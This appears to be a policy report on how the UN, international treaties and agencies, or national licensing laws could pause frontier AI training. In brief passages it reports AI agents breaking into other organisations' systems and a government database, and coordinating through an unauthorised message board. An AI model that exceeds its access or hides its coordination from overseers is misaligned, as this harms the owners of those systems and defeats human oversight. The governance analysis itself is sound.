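Part of Resolution 1540 would not work for AI, because the resolution covers only people and organisations "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", and a laboratory with a government licence or contract has that authority. The resolution also did not restrict the five permanent members' own nuclear arsenals, which helps explain why they could all vote for it. An AI resolution with the same exemption would not cover a government's own programme or a company working for it, but without the exemption the permanent members would be voting to restrain themselves.

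States have implemented Resolution 1540 slowly and unevenly. First reports were due within six months, but two years after the vote about a third of UN members had not reported. More than 180 have now reported at least once. The resolution's committee mostly records which laws exist, and it has no inspectors to check whether anyone obeys them. Its reviews have found that states have made more progress in prohibiting weapons than in securing materials, and that security is particularly weak for biological materials. Many poorer states lack the staff to write and apply the rules. The Council has never punished a state for falling behind. In 2022 it extended the committee's mandate by ten years.

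For AI, such gaps would do little harm at first, because few countries have enough chips for a frontier training run. They would matter more as data centres spread, since a developer could move to a country that had passed no law. The Council itself can act quickly. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it ordered all states to stop the financing of terrorism.

### A resolution against a permanent member

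Suppose an American laboratory starts a training run that most governments think is dangerous, and the US government refuses to stop it. France drafts a resolution that calls the run a threat to the peace, orders the United States to halt it, and forbids all states to supply the laboratory with chips until the run stops.

1. France asks for a meeting. The United States objects, but the agenda is a procedural matter, so nine votes are enough.
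2. The Council hears the evidence. It has no AI inspectors and no practical way into an American data centre, so it relies on the company, whistleblowers and other countries' intelligence services.
3. Fourteen members vote for the resolution and the United States votes against it. The resolution fails.

Article 27 requires a party to a dispute to abstain, but only when the Council is voting on how to settle the dispute peacefully, which usually results in a recommendation. An accused state on the Council can still vote on sanctions or force. In 1986 the United States vetoed a resolution that only called on it to comply with an International Court of Justice judgment against it in a case brought by Nicaragua.

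The result would be the same if the laboratory were Chinese. A country without a veto would be more exposed, but one of the five permanent members might protect it, as Russia protected Syria. That member could also be the home country of the company that owned the data centre.

The Council is therefore more useful for extending an agreement than for starting one. If the United States and China had already agreed to stop, and the other three permanent members did not object, a resolution modelled on Resolution 1540 could bind all other UN members within weeks, whereas a new treaty would bind only the states that joined it. Either country could still break the pause later and veto any penalty. It would remain legally bound by the resolution, but the Council could not enforce the pause against it.

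### Uniting for Peace

After an American veto, France could take the matter to the General Assembly under the 1950 "Uniting for Peace" resolution, which the United States promoted during the Korean War to get around Soviet vetoes. When a veto stops the Council from acting, nine Council members or a majority of UN members can call an emergency Assembly session within 24 hours. The Assembly can then recommend joint measures, including sanctions. It can recommend force only after a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and a training run would hardly qualify as either.

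These remain recommendations, because the Assembly cannot give itself a power that the Charter assigns to the Council. The International Court of Justice confirmed in 1962 that only the Council can require coercive action.

In February 2022 Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on its invasion of Ukraine, and the Council called an emergency session of the General Assembly. The Assembly voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia withdraw. Russia did not withdraw, but the vote gave political support to governments that had chosen to impose sanctions. A similar vote on AI might persuade countries that make chips or chipmaking machines to stop supplying a country that broke the pause, but each would decide for itself and bear the cost.

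### The UN's AI bodies

The UN's newest AI institutions study and discuss the technology but have no power to restrain it. In 2024 all 193 members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments to cooperate on AI and other digital matters. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel and a regular conference on AI.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who must summarise existing research each year in a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report. The panel cannot demand a company's records, and its remit excludes military AI, although a pause would have to cover armed forces too. In September 2026 it published a brief on the break-in at Hugging Face. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the brief described how OpenAI's agents had coordinated through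 an unauthorised message board. The brief gives governments a common account of an event they would otherwise know about mainly from the companies involved.

The conference is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and is due to meet next in New York in 2027. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that more than 3,000 people and delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva. The Panel presented its preliminary report there. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists the initiatives that Secretary-General António Guterres announced at the meeting, including a child safety pledge and a fund for AI. None of the initiatives it lists would limit training.

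Radio Rebelde's *Artificial Intelligence Joins UN Agenda as a Global Governance Priority* quotes Isabella Wilkinson of Chatham House, a British think tank, who called the two bodies "a symbolic triumph" but expected them to be "mostly powerless". Tony Oweke, a former Kenyan diplomat who helped to create them, told Stokel-Walker that the first chance to give them more power is a review in 2027 or 2028.

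### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

In September 2026, the Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. It had debated AI before, including a year earlier under South Korea's presidency, as the United Nations' transcript of *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025) records. France, which held the presidency in September 2026, called the meeting because of the summer's accidents. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, explains in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026) that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems although both companies had promised better security. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

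Four outside experts addressed the Council, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, asked for the most. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* calls for governments to license frontier AI as they license medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system was safe before training it and again before releasing it. Bengio also said that companies can slow down, rejecting their claim that competition prevents it.

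The company heads made narrower proposals, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what models can do, and fast reporting of incidents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and building systems to verify commitments. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face wanted companies to publish full records of what their agents do, and favoured more open-source AI to keep power from concentrating in a few firms. However, nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. In Xinhua's account, none of them asked the Council for a binding order.

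France had also invited two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026). Neither was among the four guest speakers.

The permanent members disagreed about whether the UN should have any authority over AI:

- **France** wanted states to write common rules within the UN, and said that capabilities should grow no faster than people's ability to understand and control them.
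- **Britain** said that governments must ensure that AI is safe and its makers transparent, according to Shang and Tan (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report for Xinhua.
- **China** supported the UN as the main channel for governing AI and wanted a global framework soon. It also insisted on each country's right to choose its own AI technology, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026).
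- **Russia** said that states should decide on controls nationally, and that any international dialogue must rest on consensus.
- **The United States** said that rapid progress was no reason to press pause. Its representative, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A day earlier President Trump had told the General Assembly that international oversight of AI was a "globalist scheme".

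Given these positions, the United States would probably have vetoed a resolution like 1540, and Russia might have too. China's support for the UN does not imply support for a pause. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, spoke of emergency response and developing countries' share in the technology, and attacked the "digital hegemony" of major powers. A framework that spread AI more widely would address much of this without slowing anyone's AI development.

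Liberia, an elected member, argued that any technology that affects war, sovereignty and stability is "squarely within the purview of the Council". That answers the legal question under Article 39, but the vote depends on the permanent members.

### Convening without the power to stop

Nighat Dad, a former member of the Scientific Panel, told Stokel-Walker that only a few AI companies and the governments of the countries where they are based can slow the AI race. Dad thinks the UN can make sure the rest of the world has a say in its direction. AsiaOne's *UN chief urges global AI co-operation* (2026) reports that Guterres also put national action first, but called global coordination "indispensable". Asked whether the September gathering could become an AI summit, Guterres said there was no time to prepare one.

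Under the Charter, the governments that host the leading AI laboratories can veto a Security Council order to stop them, so the Council cannot force a pause on those governments. But a host government that wanted to pause would still find the UN useful, because it would need other countries to be bound as well. *Aware but Unwired* recommends working with the tools the Council already has, including regular briefings on AI and a clearer view of when AI threatens the peace, because the permanent members would not agree on a new body. If the Council had decided before an emergency what counts as a threat to the peace, it could vote sooner.

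The UN could act more quickly on the reporting of AI incidents. Bengio and the three company heads all asked for such reporting, and Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Stokel-Walker that the UN could manage it. The General Assembly could recommend a common definition of an incident and a shared reporting system at any time, without a vote in the Council. Governments would then learn of dangerous behaviour sooner, but the United States and China would still decide whether their own laboratories stopped.

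## How could the United Nations be made strong enough?

Governments could give the United Nations more power over AI, but every route needs the consent of the countries it would restrain. The mildest option is a treaty that sets out general principles and leaves binding limits until later. The most ambitious is a world authority with the sole right to build frontier models. The times in the table are estimates based on the closest precedents.

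| Route | Who must agree | Likely time | Power gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework convention with protocols | Each state that it would bind | One to three years for the framework, then two to 15 for binding limits | Whatever the protocols contain |
| AI agency with its own statute | The founding states, then each state that admits inspectors | About four years to open, longer to inspect widely | Inspection and reporting |
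| Amendment of the UN Charter | 129 of 193 members, including all five permanent members | About two years if the five are willing | Could include binding orders against a permanent member |
| World authority as sole developer | At least every state with a frontier laboratory | Unknown | Control of the technology itself |

### A framework convention with later protocols

A framework convention sets general aims and institutions and leaves binding detail to later treaties, called protocols. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested one for AI at the General Assembly on 26 September 2026. He wanted rigorous testing before release and clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, but said it was "too late to call for a halt", given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at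 stake. IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026) reports that he cited the treaties on climate change and the law of the sea as examples.

The General Assembly could open negotiations on a convention by a vote that no country can veto. Delegates would then draft the text, usually by consensus, and each government would sign and ratify it. In the United States, ratification normally takes two-thirds of the Senate. The convention would take effect after an agreed number of ratifications and bind only the states that had joined. A protocol to halt frontier training would have to go through the same steps.

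Binding limits on greenhouse gas emissions took far longer to achieve than the first climate treaty. Negotiators finished the UN climate convention in May 1992, after 15 months, and it took effect in March 1994 without binding limits on any country's emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 set such limits for industrialised countries. Before it could take effect, 55 countries had to ratify it, including industrialised ones that had produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001, the others could not reach 55 per cent without Russia, which ratified only in late 2004. The first period of binding limits began in 2008, almost 16 years after governments had agreed the convention.

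Even then, the limits did not apply to either of today's leading AI powers. The United States never ratified the protocol, and China had no target because it counted as a developing country. Canada withdrew when it was about to miss its target, and faced no penalty. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the climate convention itself.

Governments acted much faster on ozone. They signed a framework convention in March 1985 and the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and the first limits applied from 1989. A few companies made most of the ozone-depleting chemicals, and the largest, DuPont, came to support international limits. AI also has few leading developers, and several of them say they want a slower pace. But the United States, which pushed for the ozone limits, opposes global governance of AI as of 2026.

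An AI protocol would need its own rule for when it takes effect. The United States and China hold roughly 90 per cent of the compute behind the leading AI systems, according to The Next Web's July 2026 article on the UN scientific panel's preliminary report. If the protocol had to wait for countries with nearly all the world's compute to join, either country could delay it, as Russia delayed the Kyoto Protocol. Without that requirement, it could take effect sooner, but it might bind only countries that have no frontier laboratories.

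One framework convention on AI already exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in September 2024, and the signatories include the United States, Canada and Japan. *Governance by Design* (2026) describes the convention's obligations as very abstract, with each country carrying them out through its own laws. The convention also exempts activities that protect national security, and a government could use this exemption for its most advanced AI projects.

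A framework can contain stronger terms from the start. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Cass-Beggs and others for a Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges. The convention would reserve models above a "tolerable" level of risk for an international laboratory. It would also prohibit models above an "unacceptable" level until adequate controls exist, which would be a conditional pause. Governments would have to agree on how to measure risk before they could apply this prohibition, and that would probably take longer than agreeing on the principle.

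### An agency with its own inspectors

Five days before Balakrishnan's speech, a group of leaders had asked for something closer to an inspectorate. Finland and Norway led the statement, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its three requests are addressed to different groups:

1. Companies should adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation".
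2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to scientific expertise.
3. UN members should "build on existing international mechanisms and explore creating an international institution". Its job would be to "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The first signatories came from the European Commission and 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed a day later, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). France reportedly joined within days, and by 2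 November about 30 countries had signed (Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026)).

The signatories want companies to test models before deployment, but they did not ask for a pause, so laboratories could still train them. States would meet once a capability had crossed a threshold, and the text does not specify what they could then decide. Garekar describes the statement as a demand for binding government oversight, but the signatories committed UN members only to explore an institution.

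The General Assembly could create an AI office within months, as it created the scientific panel, but it could not oblige any country to admit inspectors. States would need a treaty for that, and the usual model is the IAEA. President Eisenhower proposed the agency in December 1953, and a conference of 81 countries approved its statute in October 1956. The statute needed 18 ratifications, including at least three from five named nuclear countries, and took effect in July 1957. Inspectors still needed each state's agreement. The IAEA approved its standard terms for inspecting all of a country's nuclear material only in 1971, after the Non-Proliferation Treaty had made such inspection compulsory for members without nuclear weapons.

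Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, suggests that an AI equivalent of the IAEA would have access to parts of the chip supply chain, know where the largest data centres are and inspect them. The agency could also handle emergencies. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, points out that the IAEA runs a centre that shares information during a nuclear accident and passes on requests for help.

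No country has a veto on the IAEA's board, which found Iran non-compliant in June 2025 by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, even though Russia and China voted against. An AI agency with the same voting rule could formally report a violation by a permanent member of the Security Council, but that member could veto the Council's response. Wasil therefore thinks enforcement would still depend on the great powers, and cites the United States' 2024 accusation that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. The chemical weapons inspectorate opened no official investigation of Russia.

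The founders could reduce this dependence on the Council by writing penalties into the statute. Members might promise to stop selling chips to any country that a two-thirds majority of the board found in breach. Each government would still have to keep that promise, but a Security Council veto would not release it from the obligation. Countries with frontier laboratories might refuse to join on those terms, and the agency's inspectors would then have no right to enter the data centres that matter most.

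Several groups with different aims have considered a central AI institution. In its 2024 report, the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence did not yet recommend an AI agency, but thought states might need one with powers of verification and enforcement if the risks became more serious and concentrated. Experts mostly from Chinese companies and institutes argue for a UN-centred system in the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025). They object to export controls, which they say make countries less willing to cooperate on safety. OpenAI prefers a body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). Sam Altman's July 2026 article on the subject did not mention the UN, according to a commentary from the National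 University of Singapore (NUS).

These groups want different things from an agency. China would hardly accept inspectors from an American-led body while American export controls stayed in place, and the United States would have to give up some of its advantage in chips to satisfy the Chinese experts.

### Amending the Charter

A change to the UN Charter could overcome the veto, which an agency cannot do. Governments might add a rule that nine votes in the Security Council are enough to halt a dangerous training run, or that a country accused of breaking a pause may not vote on its own case.

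Article 108 of the UN Charter requires two-thirds of all UN members to vote for an amendment in the General Assembly and two-thirds to then ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Under Article 109, two-thirds of the Assembly and any nine members of the Council can also call a conference to review the whole Charter. No permanent member can veto that conference, but its proposals need the same ratifications. Each of the five can therefore block any reform of its own veto. In the United States, 34 of the 100 senators could block an amendment even if the president supported it.

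UN members have amended the Charter only a few times, and never to weaken the veto. The most important amendment enlarged the Security Council from 11 members to 15. When the General Assembly voted for it in December 1963, France and the Soviet Union voted against it and the United States and Britain abstained. Pressure from the newly independent countries of Africa and Asia changed their minds, and all five permanent members had ratified it by August 1965. Unlike the enlargement, a rule that allowed the Council to close an American or Chinese laboratory would take power away from permanent members.

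France and Mexico have tried to limit the veto without amending the UN Charter. They ask the Security Council's five permanent members to promise not to use it in cases of mass atrocities, and more than 100 countries support the proposal. The five could make the same promise about AI. It would not be legally binding, and a government that had decided to race ahead on AI would break it.

### A single authority that builds frontier AI

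All the routes described so far leave frontier development with companies and governments. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose moving it to one international institution. MAGIC would be the only body allowed to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Everyone outside the consortium would be under an open-ended pause.

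Member states would forbid any other training run above a compute threshold, with 10²⁴ FLOP as the suggested figure. Scholefield and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act treats models as a systemic risk from 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times MAGIC's threshold. Cloud companies would have to refuse larger runs. Members would check each other's enforcement and deny chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment to countries that stayed out or cheated. Hausenloy and colleagues are too optimistic in expecting little extra monitoring at home. They reason that cloud companies already track what their customers run, but Google, Meta and xAI now train models in their own data centres.

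MAGIC would work in a highly secure facility, cut off from the internet, in a neutral country such as Singapore. Its researchers would begin with models no more capable than existing ones and try to make them provably safe. If they succeeded, they would slowly build more capable models. Otherwise, they would stop and wait for new ideas. Members would share the benefits, starting with scientific results such as new medicines.

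Hausenloy and colleagues admit that a monopoly could slow safety research, since rival teams try more approaches, and they would accept a network of fewer than ten laboratories if necessary. They also admit that safety research could leak and do harm. For instance, a method for getting the same ability from a smaller model would make the largest existing models more powerful. They leave political feasibility aside, but suggest that the United States and a few other countries could first impose national moratoria and then build a treaty on them.

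*Taking control* (2023), by Miotti and Akash Wasil, pairs the consortium with a worldwide cap on compute. It also gives the consortium the task of preventing others from developing advanced AI illegally, which would make one organisation both the sole developer and one of the enforcers. Other proposals keep the joint laboratory but set different limits. One reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues would reserve training runs above 10²³ FLOP for a Joint AI Safety Laboratory and ban everyone, including the laboratory, from exceeding 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

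Governments tried something similar under the law of the sea, one of Balakrishnan's examples. The 1982 convention put mining of the deep seabed under an international authority, with a company called the Enterprise to mine on its behalf. The United States refused to sign, and it has still not joined, even though governments rewrote the mining rules in 1994 to satisfy industrial countries. The Enterprise has never mined anything. Nobody was making money from the deep seabed when negotiators designed that system, whereas MAGIC would take over the most valuable work of some of the world's largest companies.

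A world body could also have its own armed force. In *World Peace Through World Law* (1958), the American lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn proposed that all countries disarm and leave security to a UN force of several hundred thousand people. Such a force could open a data centre that a government had closed to inspectors. It could not safely do so in a country that still had nuclear weapons, so the plan depends on disarmament. The plan would also need a new Charter, which any permanent member could block.

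### Who would control the controller

The most serious objection to a powerful world authority is that nobody could remove it if it went wrong. A government or director who gained control of MAGIC would have the most capable AI in the world, and no rival laboratory could detect the abuse or build a defence. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that free countries make dictatorships less stable, because they show people an alternative and give them somewhere to flee. A tyrannical world government would have no free neighbours, so it might last indefinitely.

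The UN's record supports a milder version of this worry. Peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and the epidemic killed about 10,000 people. The UN claimed immunity, and American courts dismissed the victims' lawsuits. The Security Council also froze the assets of suspected terrorists for years without giving them an independent hearing. In 2008 the EU's highest court ruled that Europe could not apply the sanctions in this way, and only then did the Council appoint an ombudsperson to review complaints from people on its al-Qaida list.

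Supporters of a world authority can reply that AI already concentrates power in a few companies and two countries, whose leaders most of the world cannot vote out. This is a good argument for an inspectorate but a weaker one for MAGIC, which would concentrate that power further. Enforcing a pause does not require building frontier AI. An agency with a limited mandate could count chips, visit data centres and publish its findings, while a separate body decided on penalties and a court heard appeals. Anyone who captured that agency would gain a great deal of information but no superior AI.

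Powerful states might capture an agency more quietly, through its board and budget. The IAEA reserves board seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and the same rule for AI would favour the United States and China. Their contributions to the budget would also give them influence. Article III of the draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would base each member's dues on the UN scale, with a minimum and a maximum. On the current UN scale those two countries pay about 42 per cent between them, and the United States has often withheld money from UN bodies it disliked.

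Voting rules can limit this influence, but rules that protect countries from abuse can also let them escape enforcement. The same draft gives the agency's council 24 hours to reach consensus on proposed changes, after which a simple majority decides. Scher and colleagues instead let each council member veto decisions of the treaty's technical body, because they think the great powers will not join otherwise. A third option is to require different majorities for different decisions. If a simple majority could halt a training run but resuming it required three-quarters, no country could block a halt at its own laboratory, and no small group could restart frontier development. However, a minority could then keep the pause in place forever.

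A sunset clause, which ends a power on a fixed date unless members renew it, would deal with that danger. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had a weaker version. After 25 years, its members had to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, and in 1995 they chose the indefinite extension. Wasil expects political tensions to end any joint project eventually, perhaps after 10, 30 or 50 years, and thinks the project should use the time for research instead of trying to delay advanced AI permanently. But with a fixed end date, every country would also know when to have its chips ready. An AI treaty would need to limit the stock of chips, or let members renew it well before it expired.

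### Slow institutions and scarce experts

Hatz's review cites Hausenloy and Dennis, who warn that AI may develop faster than institutions can respond. More than three and a half years passed between the speech that proposed the IAEA and its statute coming into force. At the growth rate Goldstein reports, the world's AI computing capacity would increase more than a hundredfold in that time. Hatz also cites Cihon and others, who think AI may end up governed by a patchwork of overlapping bodies instead of one central institution.

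Governments have sometimes moved much faster after a shock. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986. Five months later, IAEA members adopted a convention that requires countries to report nuclear accidents, and it took effect in October. They already had an agency with lawyers, experts and a regular meeting, and the new duty was modest. States can also apply a treaty provisionally before it takes effect for them, as Syria did with the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. An AI agency with few powers might therefore be worth founding early, if its statute let members add stronger powers quickly. Members would still have to consent to those powers in an emergency, and an accident alarming enough to persuade them might come too late.

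A more practical problem is hiring experts, because AI companies pay far more than the UN. Inspectors who did not understand current training methods could miss a violation. MAGIC would try to attract researchers with money and exclusive access to the best computers. An inspectorate could also borrow staff from national AI safety institutes, much as the IAEA sends its inspectors to Los Alamos for training. Scholefield and colleagues would give the work to an international network of those institutes, with authority to pause development when the risk is unacceptable. That would save years of recruitment, but the auditors would still work for the governments whose laboratories they were checking.

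## Can each country restrain the labs within its own borders?

Governments don't need a treaty to regulate companies on their own territory. They have courts, police and inspectors, which the United Nations lacks, so any international pause would depend on national governments to enforce it. Most proposals rely on licensing, which makes an activity illegal unless a regulator has approved it in advance. As of December 2026, no law in the United States, the European Union or China requires a licence to train a frontier model.

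### From application to penalty

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would not license AI developers, but its July 2026 version has many of the parts that a licensing law would need. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes them. With its figures filled in, a licence to train might work like this:

1. The law sets a trigger for needing a licence. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and adds duties for companies with revenue above $50 million that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years. A company knows its compute before it starts. Capability is closer to the actual danger, but nobody can measure it until training is under way. A test of company size catches a rich laboratory that has learned to do more with less compute, though not a small one.
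2. The developer applies. It states how much compute it will use and where, what abilities it expects, how it will protect the parameters from theft, and what would make it stop the run.
3. Evaluators test what they can. Before the run they have only earlier models and small trial versions, so they must forecast. Later they can test saved copies of the model itself. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, names four dangers to test for: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.
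4. The regulator refuses, or grants a licence with conditions. It might cap the total compute, require new tests at set points, or forbid the company to use the unfinished model for AI research.
5. Inspectors compare computing logs, electricity use and staff accounts with what the licence allows.
6. If the developer breaks the conditions or a test reveals a serious danger, the regulator suspends the licence. Under the bill, defying an emergency order costs up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully is a crime.

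Fines alone might not deter the largest companies. A fine of $10 million a day for one violation would total $3.65 billion over a year. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic was aiming for a stock market valuation above $2 trillion. At that valuation, the fine would be less than 0.2 per cent of the company's value. Executives would find it harder to treat the risk of prison as a business cost.

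### How licensing becomes a pause

A regulator can turn this licensing system into a pause by issuing no licences for training runs above a limit, say 10²⁷ FLOP. Companies could keep training smaller models, and the inspectors and penalties would stay in place. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly issued no new operating licences for almost a year after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, while it revised its safety requirements.

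The wording of the law determines whether a regulator may impose a pause by refusing licences. If every applicant who meets a fixed standard is entitled to a licence, a company that meets it can sue for one. To prevent such lawsuits, the legislature could write a limit on AI development into the law, or demand evidence that no developer yet has, such as proof that it can control a more capable model. A pause that depended on evidence would end when somebody produced it, which could take a very long time. In 1976 California banned new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a permanent way to dispose of their waste, and the ban is still in force 50 years later.

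A power to issue emergency orders is weaker than a licensing requirement, because training continues unless an official acts. The July version of the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90 days. To stop one model for a year, the Secretary would need a provisional order, a final order and three renewals, with a new finding for each renewal. The developer could challenge the orders in court, and a general worry about the pace of AI would not be enough to justify them.

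### Licences to train, to use and to release

Requiring a licence to release a model, like other limits on deployment, leaves the company free to use thousands of copies internally to develop a successor. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, an earlier Senate bill, excluded such internal use from its definition of deployment, which covered only access "outside the custody of the developer".

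Requiring a licence for internal use would close much of this gap, and matters most if the fear is recursive self-improvement. The law would have to define where testing ends and use begins, because a developer needs to run a model to find out whether it is dangerous. The OpenAI prototype that helped to break into Hugging Face was being tested at the time.

Only a licence required before training can prevent a model from being built. But the regulator must then judge a model that does not exist yet, and a cautious regulator might refuse many harmless ones. Bengio's proposal to the Security Council would require licences for both training and release.

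### The law in the United States, the European Union and China

| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers must report | Safety plans and serious incidents, under state laws | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and serious incidents | Security assessments and details of algorithms, for many public services |
| What needs approval first | Nothing by statute, though the administration has cleared major releases | Nothing | Public launch, in practice |
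| Who can order a stop | The Commerce Department, through export controls | The European Commission, for models on the EU market | The Cyberspace Administration and other authorities |
| Whether the order can reach training | Only indirectly | No | Not under the rules for public services |

In the United States, the states have gone further than Congress in regulating AI developers. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. None of these laws requires a company to get permission before training a model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, although OpenAI publicly supported licensing when the debate began.

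The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model's training compute reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. The Commission may therefore hear about a training run before it finishes. Developers must also test for serious risks and reduce them. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, and it can also order a model restricted or withdrawn from the European market. An American company could respond by keeping the model out of Europe and continuing to use it at home.

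China comes closest to licensing AI, but mainly to control what its citizens read. Under rules from 2023, companies whose chatbots could influence public opinion must submit a security assessment and register their algorithms. In practice, officials test a chatbot before its public launch, and much of the testing concerns political content. The rules exempt research on systems that are not offered to the public. But the government can restrain companies in other ways. In November 2020, regulators halted the record share sale of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start.

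### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The US government has already taken frontier models off the market, using a law written for exports. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received a directive at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June to cut off all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It could comply only by switching both models off for every customer. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The department withdrew the controls about three weeks later, in an announcement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

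The government did not publish the order. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, and replied that the method found only minor flaws that other public models could find too. The company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

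Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the directive's most likely legal basis. The act lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs an export licence. The department has often done this for chip sales to China, but never this broadly. The power applies only when foreigners have access, so it would not directly stop American staff from training a model in an American data centre. It would still hurt any laboratory with many foreign researchers.

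The episode is good evidence that a government can act fast enough, since both models were offline by the next day. But it has obvious defects as a way to run a pause. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed, and to change the list of approved users "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The Office of Sen. Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) shows that in August several senators were still asking which legal powers the administration meant to use and which officials would decide.

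The order also affected companies that had not received it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points out that two weeks later, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and launched it widely only after officials agreed. An executive order of 2 June had expressly stated that it did not create any "mandatory governmental licensing". It only encouraged developers to give the government 30 days of access before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

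### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump called "morally binding". Basu reports that the accord sets out four levels of checks on each company, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and allows for later laws. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the accord but called it only "a start".

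The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would break no law, but it has had some effect. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has set up a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, and that the force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If the auditors find something alarming, the company would have to stop voluntarily, or the government would have to find a legal power outside the accord to stop it.

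### The bills before Congress

Congress had passed no frontier AI law by early December 2026. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but to enact a law they would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

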